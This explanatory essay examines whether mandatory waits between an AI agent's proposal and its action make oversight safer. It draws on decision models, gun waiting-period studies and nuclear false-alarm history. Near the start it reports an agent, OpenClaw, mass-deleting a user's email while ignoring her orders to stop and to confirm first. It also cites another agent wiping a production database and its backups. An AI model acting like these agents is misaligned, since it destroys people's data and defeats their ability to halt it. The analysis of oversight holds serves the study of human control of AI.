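# Mandatory human delays in fast AI systems: when waiting makes a decision safer

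## What a required human delay is

In late February 2026, an AI assistant called OpenClaw began mass-deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, and kept going despite her messages telling it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on (Krebs on Security, 2026).

A mandatory human delay is a rule that requires a fast system to wait between proposing an action and carrying it out, so that a person can look at the proposal and stop it if necessary. The wait is a *hold*, and the person who must decide during it is the *reviewer*. The system might be a software agent (an AI program that pursues a goal by running commands, editing files and calling other programs), a trading system or a weapon. Every hold takes time, and a reviewer can wait ten minutes and still approve the wrong thing,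 so how much safety a hold adds is an open question.

### Decision latency

*Decision latency* is the time from the moment a person could first know that a decision is needed to the moment their decision takes effect. It includes any time lost to inattention, and it runs until the decision takes effect because the situation keeps changing in the meantime. In the notation of *LAVQA* (2025), a framework for people who guide self-driving cars remotely, the operator looks at the road at time t and picks a lane change, and the car carries it out at t + τ. By then the other cars have moved, so the operator has to anticipate what the road will look like at t + τ.

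NUREG-2114, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission review of research on human cognition, divides nuclear plant operators' work into detecting and noticing, understanding, deciding, acting, and teamwork. For a reviewer working alone, decision latency is the time the first four take: seeing the alert, working out what the system is about to do, deciding, and pressing the button. Teamwork adds time when the reviewer has to call a colleague.

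A person can control an action only if

T > n + u + d + a + m

where T is the time available, n, u, d and a are the times for noticing, understanding, deciding and acting, and m is a margin. Setting T against what the person needs gives the *time budget*. T ends at the last moment when stepping in still does some good, which may come well before the harm is visible. It also begins later than one might hope. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* counts the total time from the event that starts the trouble, and part of that total has gone before any cue reaches the operator.

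Take an agent that is about to delete a database table, with invented but plausible figures for the human side. The reviewer needs 30 seconds to notice the alert, 50 to find out what the table holds and whether a backup exists, 15 to decide and 5 to respond: 100 seconds in all. For the machine side there is a measurement. In the tests behind *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a tool that screens agents' actions, an agent running on the model GPT-5.5 took 3.75 seconds per step. With no hold, then, the reviewer has about four seconds and needs 100. By the time they press stop, the agent has finished another 26 steps. (Real cases are not much gentler: the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the figure in its title.)

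A 100-second hold may be too short, because 100 seconds is only the average time a reviewer needs. The NRC focuses on the probability that the time required exceeds the time available before something bad happens. In one confined-space scenario, it compares a bell curve of times required with a fixed 60 seconds. If reviewers' times for the deletion follow a normal distribution around 100 seconds with a standard deviation of 25, a 100-second hold ends before the reviewer finishes half the time. A 120-second hold ends too soon about one time in five, and a 150-second hold about one time in 44. The margin m therefore has to be based on how much reviewers' times vary. PNNL (2024), a US national laboratory, warns that single-number estimates can mask the risk of running out of time.

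The fatal Uber crash of March 2018 did not meet this condition. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) takes the timeline from the official accident report. The self-driving system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds and predicted a collision only 1.5 seconds before impact. It warned the human driver with 0.2 seconds left, and the driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. She had been looking down and bears some of the blame for that. But the car alerted her only after 5.4 of the 5.6 seconds had passed, which left her roughly one human reaction time.

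A hold would not have helped there, because the car was already moving towards the pedestrian. A hold lengthens T only when the system's own action would start the harm. For example, a database table is safe for another three minutes while someone reviews the proposed action.

### Allowing time, forcing a wait, slowing the machine

People use "delay" for three different measures.

Allowing a person time means that the action waits until the reviewer is ready, but the reviewer doesn't have to wait before deciding. If a system holds a deletion for up to ten minutes and the reviewer clicks "approve" after two seconds, the hold has worked as designed but may have had no benefit.

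A required human delay prevents anyone from releasing an action before a set time has passed. For example, the approve button might stay grey for the first minute. The delay doesn't guarantee that anyone spends that minute reading.

Slowing the machine means lowering the rate at which it does everything. If the agent's steps are spaced 100 seconds apart, its output falls from 960 steps an hour to 36. An observer could then follow along, but unless somebody is watching and can step in, the agent will make the same mistake, just later in the day. A *circuit breaker* is a more drastic measure, a rule that halts a whole system when a measured limit is crossed, such as a number of deletions per minute, without requiring human judgement at that moment.

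Yue had none of the three. She had told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting", which is a request for a hold, but the program acted without confirming.

### Gates, windows and what happens when nobody answers

A hold can end in two ways. With an *approval gate*, it ends only when a person approves the action. With a *cancel window*, it ends by itself, and the action goes ahead unless someone has stopped it. If the reviewer is asleep, the action stays blocked under an approval gate but goes ahead under a cancel window.

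These two arrangements roughly match a pair of older terms. With a *human in the loop*, the system waits for a person's consent. With a *human on the loop*, it acts while a person watches and may stop it. Chiodo and colleagues class any arrangement in which the person can say only "proceed" or "halt" as trivial monitoring, because the person adds nothing to the decision except a possible stop. By that standard, a yes-or-no gate gives even a human in the loop little control. A reviewer who can change the proposal, or send it back with a question, can make more use of the delay.

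The *time-out default* is what the system does if nobody answers before the hold ends. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a draft specification for securing AI agents, requires an action that needs approval to block until the decision arrives. It also requires a configurable time limit and recommends denying the action if that limit expires. If the default is to proceed instead, the hold is a cancel window, even if it is called an approval gate.

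Denial is the natural default for a deletion, but doing nothing while waiting for a person is not always safe. When the fire system at Notre-Dame detected a fire in April 2019, it alerted an employee and not the fire brigade, because French practice is to have a person check first to avoid false callouts. The employee, who was on his third day in the job, sent a guard to look, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. According to Chiodo and colleagues, more than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. The default during the check was not to call, so the roof kept burning.

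How many of an agent's actions should wait for a human is a separate question from how capable the agent is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that a very capable agent can still have little autonomy if its designers require it to consult the user before each action.

### Why waiting might make a system safer

The natural way to test whether the delay itself makes the system safer is to measure the *catch rate*, the share of harmful proposals that reviewers stop. If the catch rate is the same with and without the delay, the delay has only postponed the harm.

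Waiting could raise it in three ways. The most familiar is by improving the reviewer's thinking. A reviewer with two minutes may spot something that a reviewer with five seconds would miss. The NRC's general method for estimating human error, which PNNL describes, adds the probability that the person runs out of time to the probability that they make a cognitive error despite having enough time. A longer hold is sure to reduce the first probability. Whether it also reduces the second depends on what the reviewer knows and whether they use the time.

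A delay can also help by giving new evidence time to arrive. For example, a test may finish, a second sensor may report, or a customer may reply that the account is still in use. *AARM* has a separate category for this, in which the system defers an action until it has collected enough context, while other actions that don't depend on it continue. This kind of delay can help even if the reviewer doesn't spend it thinking about the decision. But the evidence has to be informative, arrive before the delay ends, and reach the person deciding.

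Finally, a delay can give a colleague, a security team or the person affected time to notice the pending action and object. Their objection can prevent a mistake even when the reviewer is very confident in the wrong decision. This doesn't work if only the reviewer is notified of the pending action.

An experiment could separate the effects of extra thinking time, new information and a second person. Reviewers would first get more time alone with the same information, so any gain would have to come from thinking. Researchers could then add new information or a second person and measure what changes. The distinction matters in practice because a designer who is counting on objections from others has to publish the pending action, and greying out a button doesn't do that.

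### Who favours deliberate slowing, and who doubts it

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the research institute Data & Society, argue for "deliberate points of friction" where users can inspect, contest, redirect or halt what an agent is doing. They base this on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests such agents. In their account, timely intervention also depends on the user knowing the system's limits, seeing what it does and having real control over it, so a pause alone is not enough. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also calls friction "a must", but at an earlier stage, when an organisation is deciding whether to let AI into a safety-critical decision at all. It also warns about *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, because human involvement stops being useful once the person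 treats the AI's suggestion as beyond challenge.

Some AI developers think that frequent holds undermine their own purpose. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, written for the coding agent maker Cursor, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading permission requests carefully after seeing enough of them. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of manual prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that rules such as approval for every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It also cites their finding that new users, who approve actions one by one, interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns, while experienced users let it run and interrupt in about 9%.

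These companies' claims call for some caution, because their agents are more attractive when they interrupt less. The 93% figure is also ambiguous. If 93% of the proposals were harmless, users who accepted 93% of them could have reviewed them perfectly. A higher rate of interruption also doesn't show how many harmful actions those users caught. Still, the worry about constant prompts seems worth taking seriously. Passi and Singh share it, and want friction in chosen places without overwhelming users. The developers' complaint is mostly about how often a system prompts users, and applies much less to a rare, long hold before an irreversible action.

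Some military writers have a different objection, which is that an opponent who does not wait gets to act first.

In *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) distinguish *speed*, which is output per unit of time, from *pace*, which is how that speed is distributed over time. If the earlier agent that completes 960 steps an hour is held three times for 100 seconds each, the holds take five minutes and leave time for 880 steps. Its speed drops by about 8%, and a person has a chance to look at three decisions. Slowing every step to 100 seconds would reduce its speed by 96%.

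They use *deliberate pacing* to mean choosing when an agent keeps running and when it stops or holds back, so that people get a real chance to oversee its work. In their example, an agent picks a software component for others to build on, then writes the code and tests around it without asking anyone. A developer who reviews the finished work can still object, but much of that work may now depend on the choice. Stopping the agent too early is also a problem, because the reviewer may not yet have enough information to judge. They accept that live monitoring or a later review is sometimes enough, without slowing the agent down.

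The paper is a research proposal, not a test. It rests on an exploratory review of 20 sources, 8 academic and 12 from grey literature such as blog posts. The review searched for reasons people intentionally slow down in software development, so it was likely to find people who had such reasons, and it cannot show how often slowing down failed. Most of the sources also assume that developers write the code themselves and think while they type. An agent writes the code in seconds, but the developers' thinking still takes as long as before.

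Reichel and colleagues set out three questions for later work: when deliberate pauses benefit oversight, how the timing of a pause affects it, and how pauses at different stages of a project interact. To study timing, they plan to compare continuous monitoring, pauses before consequential decisions, and review after the fact, measuring how well developers identify, understand and influence the agent's decisions. This comparison would come fairly close to testing whether a hold helps, at least for software, but they have not run it yet.

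## Deciding whether more time would improve the decision

Until someone runs that comparison, a designer has to rely on theory and on evidence from other settings. Psychologists have a fairly simple mathematical model of the trade-off between time and accuracy, and it specifies when a longer wait is useless.

### What extra time buys

The *drift-diffusion model* describes a choice between two options as a running tally of noisy evidence. Suppose a reviewer is deciding whether to stop an agent's proposed action, which is in fact harmful. The tally starts at zero. Everything the reviewer notices moves it up, towards stopping the action, or down, towards approving it, and the reviewer decides when it reaches +a or −a. The *bound* a is how much evidence the reviewer wants before deciding. The *drift* v is the average rate at which the evidence moves the tally towards the right answer, and the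 *noise* s is the size of the tally's random fluctuations.

If the reviewer starts with no leaning either way, the chance of ending at the wrong bound is

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

and the average time to reach a bound is

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows. When the evidence is good and the reviewer is cautious, the time is close to a/v, which is distance divided by speed. The table sets s = 1 and uses arbitrary units of time.

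| Bound a | Error, helpful evidence (v = 1) | Mean time (v = 1) | Error, no usable evidence (v = 0) | Mean time (v = 0) | Error, misleading evidence (v = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 | 50% | 0.25 | 73% |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 | 50% | 1.00 | 88% |
| 2 | 2% | 1.93 | 50% | 4.00 | 98% |

When the evidence is helpful, raising the bound from 0.5 to 1 adds about half a unit of time and cuts the error from 27% to 12%. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds another 1.2 units and cuts the error to 2%. A higher bound therefore improves accuracy, but each further percentage point takes more time than the last.

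A hold, though, sets only a minimum time. The reviewer still sets the bound, and may reach a low one long before the hold ends. If the reviewer instead keeps weighing evidence for a fixed time T and then chooses whichever side is ahead, the error rate is Φ(−v√T/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With v = s = 1, the error rate is 16% after one unit of time and 2% after four.

The quality of the evidence matters more than the time allowed to review it. In a drift-diffusion model, error depends on the drift rate v (how quickly the reviewer gathers evidence) multiplied by the bound a (how much evidence the reviewer needs before deciding). If v falls to a quarter, a must be four times as high for the reviewer to be equally accurate, and reaching it takes sixteen times as long. A screen that clearly shows what a database table holds and whether a backup exists may therefore improve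 the decision more than a much longer delay would.

When the reviewer has no usable evidence, waiting longer doesn't improve the decision. Doubling the bound quadruples the time and leaves the error rate at 50%. A reviewer is in roughly this position if they see only that an agent wants to delete a table called "users_old" and can't look inside it.

Misleading evidence is worse, because waiting makes a wrong decision more likely. Suppose the agent has mistaken the live customer data for an old copy and describes it that way in its deletion request. A reviewer who studies the request carefully will become more confident that the deletion is safe. In the table, the most cautious reviewer makes the most mistakes when the evidence is misleading.

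Real evidence can also start to favor a different answer partway through a decision. In one puzzle from the *cognitive reflection test*, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Extra time helps if the person uses it to check the sum and sees that a ten-cent ball and a $1.10 bat would cost $1.20, but not if they just stay sure of their first answer.

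The model is a limited guide to holds because psychologists use it mostly for quick choices that take a second or so, and these formulas assume that evidence keeps coming at a steady rate. A reviewer with one page to read gets no new evidence after finishing it. The drift is then close to zero, and the gains from waiting probably stop sooner than the table suggests.

### Experiments that change the wait

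An experiment can test whether people use extra time at all by changing only the length of the wait. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, did this with 240 people who worked with an AI chatbot. They randomly assigned each person to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every answer to start. About half the participants produced new text, such as a slogan, and the rest worked on advice, such as improving a reply to a friend who was thinking of changing career. The software held back the chatbot's text until the wait was over, so longer waits did not mean more computation.

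The length of the wait made no significant difference to how many prompts people sent, how often they copied and pasted, the workload they reported, or their trust in the answers. But people who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the answers as more thoughtful than those who waited 2 seconds did (6.09 and 6.11, against 5.76 on a seven-point scale). The 9-second group also found the answers more useful than the 2-second group did.

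Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 63 wrote that it made little or no difference to them, and 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only five described using the time productively, such as by planning their next question or rereading the instructions.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a pause will make people reflect, but the experiment didn't directly test a hold. The participants were waiting for an answer to appear, so they had nothing to check, whereas a reviewer in a hold already has the proposal. The tasks also had no right answers, so the experiment couldn't measure whether anyone caught more mistakes. Still, it suggests that an unexplained pause may make a proposal look better considered than it is, a risk designers should take seriously. Telling the reviewer on screen that the pause is for their own checking would at least remove that misunderstanding.

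Earlier work suggests that delays can either help or hurt. Park and colleagues experimented with slowing down an algorithm's output in 2019. In their literature review, Tan and colleagues write that well-framed delays can help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect and rely on the AI less. They also cite an experiment in which adding half a second to every action in a data-visualisation tool made people explore less of the data and notice less in it. That delay slowed users' access to the evidence. A hold that also slows the reviewer's own searches and queries could easily have the same effect.

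Checking whether slower reviewers do better is not a substitute for an experiment. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant made a first choice, saw a suggestion from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then made a final choice. Asking for a first choice before showing the AI's is itself a way to make people think, apart from any delay. Final choices made in less than 2 seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds.

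This doesn't show that thinking made them worse, because the participants chose their own times and presumably took longer over the cases they found hard. They also took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice, and those cases were probably easy.

Slower decisions can also be less accurate in the drift-diffusion model, even though more evidence always helps in it. For a reviewer with a bound of 1, an easy case with a drift of 1 takes 0.76 units of time on average and has a 12% error rate, while a hard case with a drift of 0.25 takes 0.98 units and has a 38% error rate. The reviewer would still make fewer mistakes on the hard cases by taking longer over them. Anyone auditing a hold will probably find a similar pattern in its logs, but that isn't a reason to shorten the hold.

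### Cooling-off periods

The best-known evidence that a compulsory wait can save lives comes from US gun sales. Some states make handgun buyers wait, typically two to seven days, between buying a gun and receiving it. The argument is that anger and suicidal impulses can push people to harm others or themselves, but tend to pass.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, examined every change to these laws between 1970 and 2014. They used a method called *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in states that adopt a law with the change in states that don't. If gun homicides fell from 6 to 5 per 100,000 people in the adopting states, for instance, while they fell from 6 to 5.8 elsewhere, the method would credit the law with a fall of 0.8. In their version,

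log(death rate) = state effect + year effect + βW + γB + controls + error

where W is 1 if the state has a waiting period that year and B is 1 if it requires background checks on handgun sales by dealers. The state effect absorbs lasting differences between states, and the year effect absorbs changes that hit all states alike. The controls include poverty, income, alcohol consumption and age. The coefficient β then measures what goes with having a waiting period once the rest is accounted for.

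One study estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 deaths a year in an average state, and gun suicides by 7–11%. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so people didn't seem to be switching weapons.

But states choose their own laws and might adopt a waiting period when violence is about to fall anyway. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed new five-day waits in 19 states between 1994 and 1998. The estimated reduction in gun homicides was again 17%, and the estimated reduction in gun suicides was 6%.

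Some of the study's weaknesses are evident from the paper itself. The suicide result doesn't hold when the model includes a separate long-run trend for each state. The Brady Act introduced background checks along with the waiting period, and although the model has a separate term for the checks, their estimated effect changes with the choice of controls. Luca and colleagues counted some permit systems as waiting periods, though they report that the effect isn't limited to states with permits. They also acknowledge that policing and drug use may have changed differently from state to state, which no control in the model would capture.

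Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, later raised a more serious challenge to the homicide result. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information for Policy Decisions* (2020) had found "moderate" evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides. Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, then analysed death rates from 1979 to 2019 with a different model, which looks at year-to-year changes over the first five years after a law takes effect. They estimated that with waiting periods, the firearm homicide rate was 0.99 times what it would otherwise have been (95% interval 0.87 to 1.14). A 17% reduction, or a ratio of 0.83, is outside that interval. For firearm suicides the ratio was 0.98 (0.91 to 1.06).

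This doesn't settle the matter, partly because Schell and colleagues assumed in their analysis that no single law was likely to change deaths by more than about 20%, which pulls large estimates towards zero. They also warn against reading an imprecise result as proof that a law doesn't work. But two careful analyses of largely the same history give about 17% and about 1%, so a designer shouldn't rely on the 17% figure.

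The evidence on suicide is somewhat better, though estimates vary a lot. Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour wait in June 2015. Powell (2026), in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, estimates that handgun suicides then rose by about 30% (p = 0.046). Wisconsin's rate had already been climbing relative to the eight states that kept their waits, which makes an ordinary difference-in-differences comparison doubtful. Powell therefore compared Wisconsin with weighted combinations of states that matched its earlier rates. The estimate still rests on a single state's repeal and only just clears the usual 5% significance threshold.

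*The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) uses county records from 1959 to 2019 to estimate that adopting a waiting period reduces firearm suicides by 12%. Longer waits were associated with larger reductions, as one would expect if the delay itself caused them. But the paper also estimates a 37% fall among white people, who account for most firearm suicides, and that is hard to reconcile with 12% overall. After states repealed their waits, firearm suicides rose by 4.5% and suicides without firearms rose by 12.6%. Repealing a delay on gun purchases can't readily explain the larger increase, so something else was probably changing in those states.

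Arnold and Priestley's 2025 estimate is lower, at about 5%. They found the largest effects in counties at least 50 miles from a state with no waiting period, according to ICPSR's summary, *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*. That fits the idea that the wait works by keeping a gun out of reach, and it means the wait is less effective when people can easily avoid it.

Based on these studies, waiting periods probably prevent some suicides, perhaps with an effect of around 5 to 10%, but their effect on homicides is unclear. The studies also show that the effect of a delay is hard to measure when other changes are introduced at the same time. A company that adds a hold, a second approver and a better review screen in the same month will have the same trouble working out which of them helped.

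### From gun buyers to reviewers

Even if the 17% figure were certain, we could learn little from it about most AI oversight. A gun buyer who gives up the idea of hurting someone may know nothing on the fifth day that he didn't know on the first. If the wait works, it does so because what he wants has changed, without improving his judgement of the facts.

The reviewer of a database deletion usually has no strong wish to delete anything. If they wrongly approve it, they either didn't know the table was live or didn't check, and waiting five minutes doesn't by itself give them that information. Likewise, an agent that has misread its instructions will still have misread them when the hold ends.

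A delay can help when an action begins with a person's own impulse. A user might tell an agent to send a furious resignation letter, or to sell all their investments during a market panic, and a hold gives them a chance to reconsider. Reviewers can act on impulse too. An engineer three hours into an outage may approve almost anything that might end it, and a reviewer with forty requests left at the end of a shift may just want to be finished. But a ten-minute hold would leave the engineer in the same state of mind, because the pressure lasts as long as the outage does.

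### Questions to put to a proposed hold

If a hold is meant to allow time for new evidence, whoever proposes it should be able to name the evidence and say when it is due. If an automated test takes eight minutes, the hold should last until the result is in, and there is little reason for it to last longer. The Brady Act's five-day wait, for example, was meant to give police time for a background check. When an instant national check replaced it in November 1998, many states dropped their waiting periods because the original reason had gone, which also ended any cooling-off benefit. If the evidence already exists but the reviewer can't see it, the remedy is to show it to them.

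*Is the present judgement rushed?* In the earlier example, the reviewer needed 100 seconds on average to assess a deletion. A reviewer with 20 seconds is rushed and should benefit from more time, but a reviewer with ten minutes almost certainly isn't rushed and will probably gain nothing from ten more. Nuclear safety analysts use multipliers to estimate how much time pressure raises an operator's error rate. These are more useful for setting the length of a hold than for deciding whether to have one.

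Where it isn't obvious whether more time would help, the organisation can find out by giving reviewers a set of test proposals, some of them harmful, and randomly varying how long they have. Random assignment keeps the hard cases from collecting in the slow group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of harmful proposals caught, at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs roughly 350 harmful proposals in each group. A small team may not be able to manage that many, but even a much smaller trial would reveal a very large effect. If reviewers still miss many harmful proposals when they have plenty of time, the problem is more likely to be the evidence or their attention.

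*Is there an urge, and will it pass before the hold ends?* If the urge is the user's, the user needs the chance to reconsider, and sending the request to a reviewer who was never angry doesn't provide it. How the hold ends also matters. A gun buyer still has to collect the gun after the waiting period, so someone who has lost interest can just not turn up. With a cancel window, a resignation letter goes out unless its author remembers to stop it. An approval gate that requires the author to confirm the next morning is closer to a gun waiting period.

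## How short deadlines create danger in military command

Military planners have thought about short deadlines for longer than almost anyone, because a president who hears that missiles are on the way has little time to decide how to respond. Much of their thinking concerns *launch on warning*, a policy of being able to fire nuclear missiles after detecting an attack and before it lands. Under this policy, everyone from the radar operator to the president has to act before the incoming missiles arrive.

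### From launch to decision

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Satellites detect its exhaust heat soon after launch, but ground radars can't detect it until some minutes later, when it rises above their horizon. Warning officers judge whether the signals show a real attack. If they think so, senior commanders join a conference call and reach the president, who hears a briefing, chooses an option and gives an order. The launch crews then need time to carry it out.

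According to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023), the United States adopted its version, "launch under attack", in 1979. Officials feared that a surprise Soviet strike could destroy the command posts and the Minuteman missiles in their silos. Planners reserved five of the 30 minutes for the launch sequence, which left 25 for everything before it.

Published figures for the president's time to decide range from 3 to 25 minutes, largely because they measure different periods. The 25 minutes include detection, assessment and communication as well as the decision. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin in War on the Rocks, gives the president less than ten minutes, counting only the time to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, gives three to seven minutes in his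 memoir *From the Shadows* (1996), counted from the Soviet launch. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoir of having six minutes. He was thinking of submarines near the coast, whose missiles could reach the White House in six to eight minutes.

The two longest figures are compatible. If detection, assessment and the phone calls take 15 of the 25 minutes, the president has ten left. Any delay in those earlier steps leaves the president less time.

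Warning officers can report sooner if they accept more mistakes. An instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, sets out when they should. The command issued it in 2011 and released it under a freedom-of-information request in 2018, and Hayes (2026) published it with a commentary in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. For missiles aimed at forces in a particular region, flight times are so short that commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. For an attack on North America, the instruction leaves "little room for error". This difference makes sense because a false regional warning may make soldiers lose a few minutes taking shelter, while a false warning of an attack on North America could lead the president to retaliate and start a nuclear war.

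The instruction also contains a small check that commanders may drop when time is short. In peacetime, an operator at a regional warning unit must take two separate actions to send a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. During a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce that to one. The check only guards against accidental releases, and the same person takes both actions, so losing it may not matter much. But the regional and strategic systems share satellites and ground stations, and Hayes worries that a regional error could now spread within seconds or minutes to the global system. (The instruction may have changed since 2011.)

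### What people did with the time

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed data from a test scenario into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers spent about six minutes checking with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a launch.

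Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip put twos where zeros belonged in the count of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. This time officers noticed that the displays at different command posts disagreed, and again the sensors themselves had detected no missiles. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) covers both alarms, as do documents collected by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University.

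Gates describes how Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, experienced one of these alarms, though historians aren't sure which one. Brzezinski got a call in the middle of the night reporting that 220 missiles were coming. He decided to wait for confirmation before waking the president. A second call raised the number to 2,200. About a minute before he planned to phone the president, he got a third call reporting that the other warning systems showed no launches.

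In the Soviet missile alarm of 26 September 1983, radar evidence came too late to inform the duty officer's decision. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), he told his superiors within minutes that the alarm was false, before ground radars could have detected anything. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new system, but he later said he had been only about half sure. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as rocket exhaust.

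In the two American cases, people used the time to check a second source of evidence. Petrov relied mostly on what he already knew about how a war would start. A longer wait would have given him the radar reading, and his superiors would not have had to depend on one officer's good sense.

President Kennedy had much longer to decide during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He learned on 16 October that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and recordings of that day's meetings show him leaning towards an air strike. His advisers argued in secret for most of a week while reconnaissance flights brought in more photographs, and several advisers changed their minds. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade instead. In a television interview that December, he said he didn't think they would have chosen as prudently if they had had to act in the first 24 hours.

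Later evidence supports Kennedy's praise of his own decision, although he had an obvious interest in praising it and nobody can test what would have happened with a shorter deadline. The Soviet force in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which the Americans didn't know about, so an air strike followed by an invasion could have gone very badly. But the delay also gave Soviet crews time to get the missiles ready.

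### Why one alarm is weak evidence

A second source matters so much because, when attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the warning system is accurate. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and that the warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. When an alarm goes off, the chance that it is real is only about one in a thousand.

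In a million days, which is about 2,700 years, there will be roughly one attack and 1,000 false alarms. So about one alarm in a thousand is real. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared,

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.1%

Now add a second sensor with the same error rates, whose mistakes have nothing to do with the first one's. If it also reports an attack, the probability is

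(0.99² × 0.000001) / (0.99² × 0.000001 + 0.001² × 0.999999) ≈ 50%

If it reports nothing, the probability falls to about one in 100,000. All these figures depend on how likely an attack was beforehand, so the table also gives them for a crisis in which the daily chance of an attack is one in a thousand.

| Evidence | Ordinary day (1 in 1,000,000) | Crisis (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 0.1% | 50% |
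| Both sensors report an attack | 50% | 99.9% |
| One reports an attack, the other reports nothing | 0.001% | 1% |

These rates are invented, but the pattern would hold for any rare event. On an ordinary day, a commander who acts on one alarm is almost certainly wrong. In a crisis, the same alarm is about as likely to be real as false, and checking the other sensor would make the commander nearly certain which it is. Extra minutes are valuable because they allow that check. Watching the first sensor for longer would not give the same certainty.

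American practice already calls for *dual phenomenology*, which means confirming a launch with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar. The different principles matter because the calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. If whatever fools one sensor has a 10% chance of fooling the other, an alarm from both on an ordinary day is only about 1% likely to be real. The 1979 test data would have caused this kind of shared error if officers had only compared one NORAD screen with another.

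Better machines could also improve the first reading. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise the chance that a single alarm on an ordinary day is real from 0.1% to 1%, so 99 in every hundred such alarms would still be false.

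It could also make people too trusting. Falcone and colleagues point out that a warning system will be right nearly every day just by reporting no attack, so its operators may come to think it more accurate than it is. At the rates above, a system that never reported an attack would be right on 999,999 days out of a million.

### The fear of being too late

A short deadline is dangerous even when only one country has one, and more so when two do, because each has a reason to worry that the other will act hastily. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, illustrated this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking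 the same.

A small model shows what drives this. Let a country lose A if it strikes first and B if the enemy strikes first, where B is larger, and nothing if there is no war. Let p be the probability it gives to an imminent enemy attack. Waiting has an expected cost of pB, so striking first looks better when

p > A/B

If the country's weapons would survive an attack, being hit first (B) is only a little worse than striking first (A). With A at 90 and B at 100, the country would have to be 90% sure of an attack before it struck. If an enemy strike would destroy most of its weapons, A might be 50 and B 100, and a 50% chance of attack would be enough for it to strike. The enemy can work out that its opponent is now quicker to shoot, so it has more reason to shoot early. This raises p, the probability of an attack, on both sides, even though neither wants a war.

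Schelling later called the advantage of acting quickly the "premium on haste" and thought it the most dangerous thing anyone could build into military forces. On this argument, whether a delay is safe depends on what will survive it. A country whose missiles are hidden in submarines can safely wait, and its enemy can see this and so fears it less.

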